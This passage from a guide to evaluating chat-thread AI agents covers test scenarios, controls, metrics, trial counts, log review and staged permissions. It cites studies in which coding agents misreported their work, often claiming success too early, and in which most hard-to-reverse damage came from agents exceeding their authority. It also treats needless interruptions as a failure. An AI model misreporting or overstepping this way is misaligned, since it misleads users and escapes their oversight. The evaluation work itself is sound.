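| Tuesday 10:00 to 11:20 | Chen's correction, Ana's new date, Dana's reply | Three chat events |
| Wednesday 9:00 | Ben writes "Approved" | Message to the agent |
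| After that | The agent reports the problem and asks Ana what she wants | Reference action |
| Wednesday 9:30 | Ana chooses River Hall for 150 guests | Message to the agent |
| After that | The agent sends Ben the price of €2,400 | Reference action |
| Wednesday 10:00 | Ben approves €2,400 for River Hall on 21 May | Message to the agent |
| After that | The agent books River Hall and sends the invitations | Reference actions |

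At the low setting, the agent gets no notifications on Tuesday and has to open the chat on Wednesday to find the changes. At the medium setting, a notification of Chen's correction activates the agent on Tuesday. Testing the agent at both settings shows how much it depends on notifications.

Meta's *Scenario Development* explains how to write such events in Python. In this sketch, `post_in_chat` and the `halls` app are pieces the developer would have to write:

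```python
correction = post_in_chat(
    sender="Chen", content="Correction: North Hall holds 120."
).depends_on(promise, delay_seconds=89400)

booking = halls.book(
    hall="River Hall", date="21 May", guests=150
).oracle().depends_on(second_approval, delay_seconds=60)
```

The first event posts Chen's correction 24 hours and 50 minutes after the agent's promise. In the second event, `.oracle()` marks the booking as part of the reference solution, and `depends_on` places it after Ben's second approval. An agent fails if it books River Hall before that approval.

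The standard checker can be too strict. It compares message counts, so a run fails if the agent warns Ana and Ben in two messages where the reference has one. The developer can write a validation function that accepts any number of messages but fails the run if the agent books North Hall or sends an invitation before Ben's second approval. The function should check every action, because an agent could book the wrong hall, cancel it and still end with the right bookings.

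Before testing an agent, the developer should run the reference solution through the test and confirm that it passes. The developer should then check that small changes to the solution get the expected verdict. A solution with a reworded message should still pass, but one with 21 May changed to 14 May should fail. For Gaia2, three people solved each scenario independently and a fourth compared their solutions. The researchers also rechecked scenarios that every model failed, and some turned out to be broken.

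### Controls

The full thread needs several variants to compare it with.

| Variant | What the agent should do | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final state: 120 places, 150 guests, 21 May, and an approval for the old plan | Report the problem | The agent can't do the task even without old values |
| No change: neutral messages of equal length replace Tuesday's | Book North Hall for 14 May | The agent passes by never booking, or fails because the thread is long |
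| Update withheld: the facts have changed, but the agent never gets Tuesday's messages | Book North Hall, wrongly but reasonably | Something other than the messages gives the answer away |
| Change at another moment: before the agent joins, while it drafts, or between two invitations | Adjust whatever it hasn't yet done and correct the rest | The agent copes only when the timing is convenient |
| Nothing relevant changes: Chen corrects the capacity to 180 and Dana writes "thanks" | Book North Hall without asking again | The agent stops at every new message |

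The first variant works like the snapshot comparison in CICM, where models that lost track of a long log answered correctly when given the final state. The withheld update is easy to overlook. If the booking app refuses 150 guests in a hall for 120, an agent can avoid the mistake without reading Chen's message. That safeguard is useful in practice, but in a test it hides whether the agent read the thread.

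Suppose the agent handles 39 of 40 runs correctly when given only the final state, 28 when given the full thread, and 2 when the update is withheld. It can do the task, and its success depends mostly on seeing the update, but it has trouble using the update when it arrives in a thread. If the agent also stops to ask in 30 of the 40 runs where nothing relevant changed, many of the 28 successes may come from general caution.

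The last variant should also include busy threads. When Andrews and colleagues added random events and tool failures to a set of scenarios, Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell from 31% to 24% at the default level and 8% at the highest. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the events and the tool failures, so a developer should vary them one at a time.

Names, dates and numbers should differ between runs. The platform can generate many scenarios from one template, but agents that do well on these may still struggle with threads that people wrote. Some scenarios should therefore come from real threads, used with permission and with private details removed.

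### What to measure

| Measure | What counts in the North Hall thread |
|---|---|
| Delivered | Chen's correction and Ana's new date are in the text sent to the model before it acts |
| Acknowledged | The agent mentions the new capacity or date |
| Used in the action | The agent doesn't book North Hall, and its later booking is for 21 May |
| Followed through | It also stops the noon invitations and doesn't reuse Ben's first approval |
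| Needless interruptions | It stops or asks when nothing relevant has changed |
| Cost | Money or tokens per correctly finished task, including failed attempts |
| Delay | Time from the update's arrival to the first action that takes account of it |

According to Meta, the platform records every event it executes in a log that can't be altered. The runtime may shorten a message before the model gets it, so the developer should also save the exact text the model receives.

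Among runs where an update was available, the share that the agent followed through is

$$P(\text{followed}) = P(\text{delivered}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{delivered}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{used}).$$

If 36 of 40 runs deliver the update, 30 of those use it and 24 of those follow it through, the overall success rate is $0.90 \times 0.83 \times 0.80 = 0.60$. Fetching messages more reliably could recover at most the four runs where the update never arrived. The formula does not include acknowledgement because an agent can use an update without mentioning it, or mention it and then ignore it.

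For the same reason, asking the agent "When is the launch?" is a poor test of whether it will book the hall for the right day. The question points the model to the date, but a booking request doesn't, and models in GroupAssistBench sometimes left out facts they could recall. The question can also remind the model of the date just before it acts, so the developer should ask it in a separate copy of the run.

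The agent's report can't replace a check of the booking itself. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which users corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 23% of these episodes, the agent misreported what it had done, typically by claiming success too early.

By default, Gaia2 counts the time a model takes to respond as delay but leaves out time lost to server errors. That is fair for comparing models, but a team deciding whether to use an agent should also measure its delay under real outages and request limits.

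### How many trials

An agent that makes no mistakes in 40 trials may still fail fairly often. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 40$, this gives 7.2%. A handy approximation is $3/n$.

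| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An agent that fails 2% of the time would get through 40 trials without a failure about 45% of the time. One failure in 40 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 11%, and showing a rate below 1% with one failure takes 473 trials in total. The developer has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because repeating a test until it produces no failures makes the bound meaningless.

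Three hundred runs of North Hall are not 300 independent threads. They can show how reliably the agent handles North Hall, but not how it handles a budget dispute. If a test repeats each thread $m$ times and the results for one thread have correlation $\rho$, a rough effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 30 threads, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same thread, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, so the bound is about 5% instead of 1%. The correlation is assumed, because it can't be estimated from a test without failures. For the same number of runs, it is usually better to test more threads with fewer repeats.

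### Reading logs of real use

Simulations contain only the problems that someone thought of, so the developer also needs to read logs of the agent's real work. Searching them only for error messages will miss failures such as a booking for the wrong day. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs in multi-agent systems often finish without any error signal.

Complaints are a better place to start. Tang and colleagues had a model look for episodes where a user objected and quote the evidence. The model then checked these candidates again and discarded 46%, often because the user had not objected or the log lacked the necessary context. Human reviewers accepted 93% of a sample of the rest. The method misses errors that users silently fixed or never noticed, and a group may not notice a wrong date until the day itself.

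The developer should also sample actions that nobody complained about. For each one, the log should let the developer reconstruct the thread at that moment and the text the model had. Suppose the agent booked 14 May after someone in the thread had changed the date to 21 May. If the model's text contained only 14 May, the update didn't reach the model. If the text contained both dates, the model failed to use the update.

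Successful runs need reading too. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found at least one error in 91% of 500 agent debates that ended with the right answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but agents failed to recover from an error in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones. These were mostly question-answering tasks with open models, but the results suggest recording whether an agent caught its own mistake as well as whether it made one.

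### Sorting failures into categories

Many studies of such logs build on MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in systems of several agents. Six expert annotators worked with seven such systems on more than 200 tasks and refined the categories over repeated rounds of comparing their labels. They ended with 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

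$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Later studies using other categories have found lower agreement. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, sorted 1,196 failures from GitHub into 65 types, and 63% of the failures fell into types with no MAST counterpart. Two people agreed on the type with a kappa of 0.65. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four categories and reached only 0.62 among three annotators, though all three picked the same step as the point of failure in 74% of cases. For the 18 yes-or-no criteria in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), agreement was 0.66 between two rounds of human labels and 0.51 between a model and the combined human labels.

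People can agree that something went wrong but hardly agree on why. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of eleven languages matched a fixed set of labels almost perfectly on whether a model's answer was correct (kappa 0.93). They matched the labels on whether the failure belonged to one particular category in only 50.7% of cases, compared with 45.7% expected by chance (kappa 0.09). A chart of failure causes can therefore look much more reliable than the labels it is based on.

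Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3% of their episodes to lost context, but they could not determine the cause in 27%, so the true share may be higher. Their two annotators gave the same causes in only 65% of a sample.

For an agent in a thread, a short list of failure types based on the measures above is probably more useful than a list of 65: not delivered, delivered but not used, used but not followed through, and needless interruption. Li and colleagues also separate faults of the agent from faults of outside tools, which made up nearly half of their GitHub cases. That distinction is worth keeping because retraining a model won't fix a chat service that drops notifications. Two people should label the same sample independently, and the team should rewrite any category they often disagree about. Each confirmed failure can then become a new test scenario.

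### What to restrict at first

In most of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the only harm was extra effort for users and lost trust. Of the 16,118 episodes, 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, and five of those affected something outside the project. Most of the 11 involved an agent exceeding its authority. Users were often there to catch mistakes, but they may be absent when an agent works in a thread overnight. The first restrictions should therefore cover actions that affect outsiders or are hard to undo.

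The thresholds below are judgments about acceptable risk, and no study has tested them.

| At first, the agent may | Results that would justify the next step |
|---|---|
| Read the thread and write drafts that a person posts | No outdated date, number or promise in 59 varied trials, and few needless questions when nothing relevant changed |
| Post in the thread and edit documents with a version history | No uncorrected errors in 299 varied trials, including changes that arrive while it drafts |
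| Take outside actions it can cancel without cost, such as a provisional booking | No wrong action in 299 varied trials of that type, with changes before, during and after the action, and successful cancellations where the plan changed |
| Send external emails, make payments or confirm bookings, each after a person approves it | For low-value actions, another 299 clean trials without that approval, a spending limit, and no wrong action in a reviewed sample of real use |

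A person who approves drafts may miss the same outdated date that the agent missed, so the share of drafts people post unchanged is weak evidence of the agent's accuracy. Someone has to check a sample of the drafts against the thread. Permission should cover one type of action at a time, since an agent that reliably makes calendar entries may not be able to handle refunds.

A failure rate of 1% means about ten wrong actions in a thousand. That may be too many for an invitation to 150 people or a large deposit, and showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 trials without a failure. It is easier to keep asking Ana to confirm these actions. If the developer changes the model or the way the runtime delivers messages, the earlier results no longer apply, and the restrictions should return until the changed agent has passed new trials.
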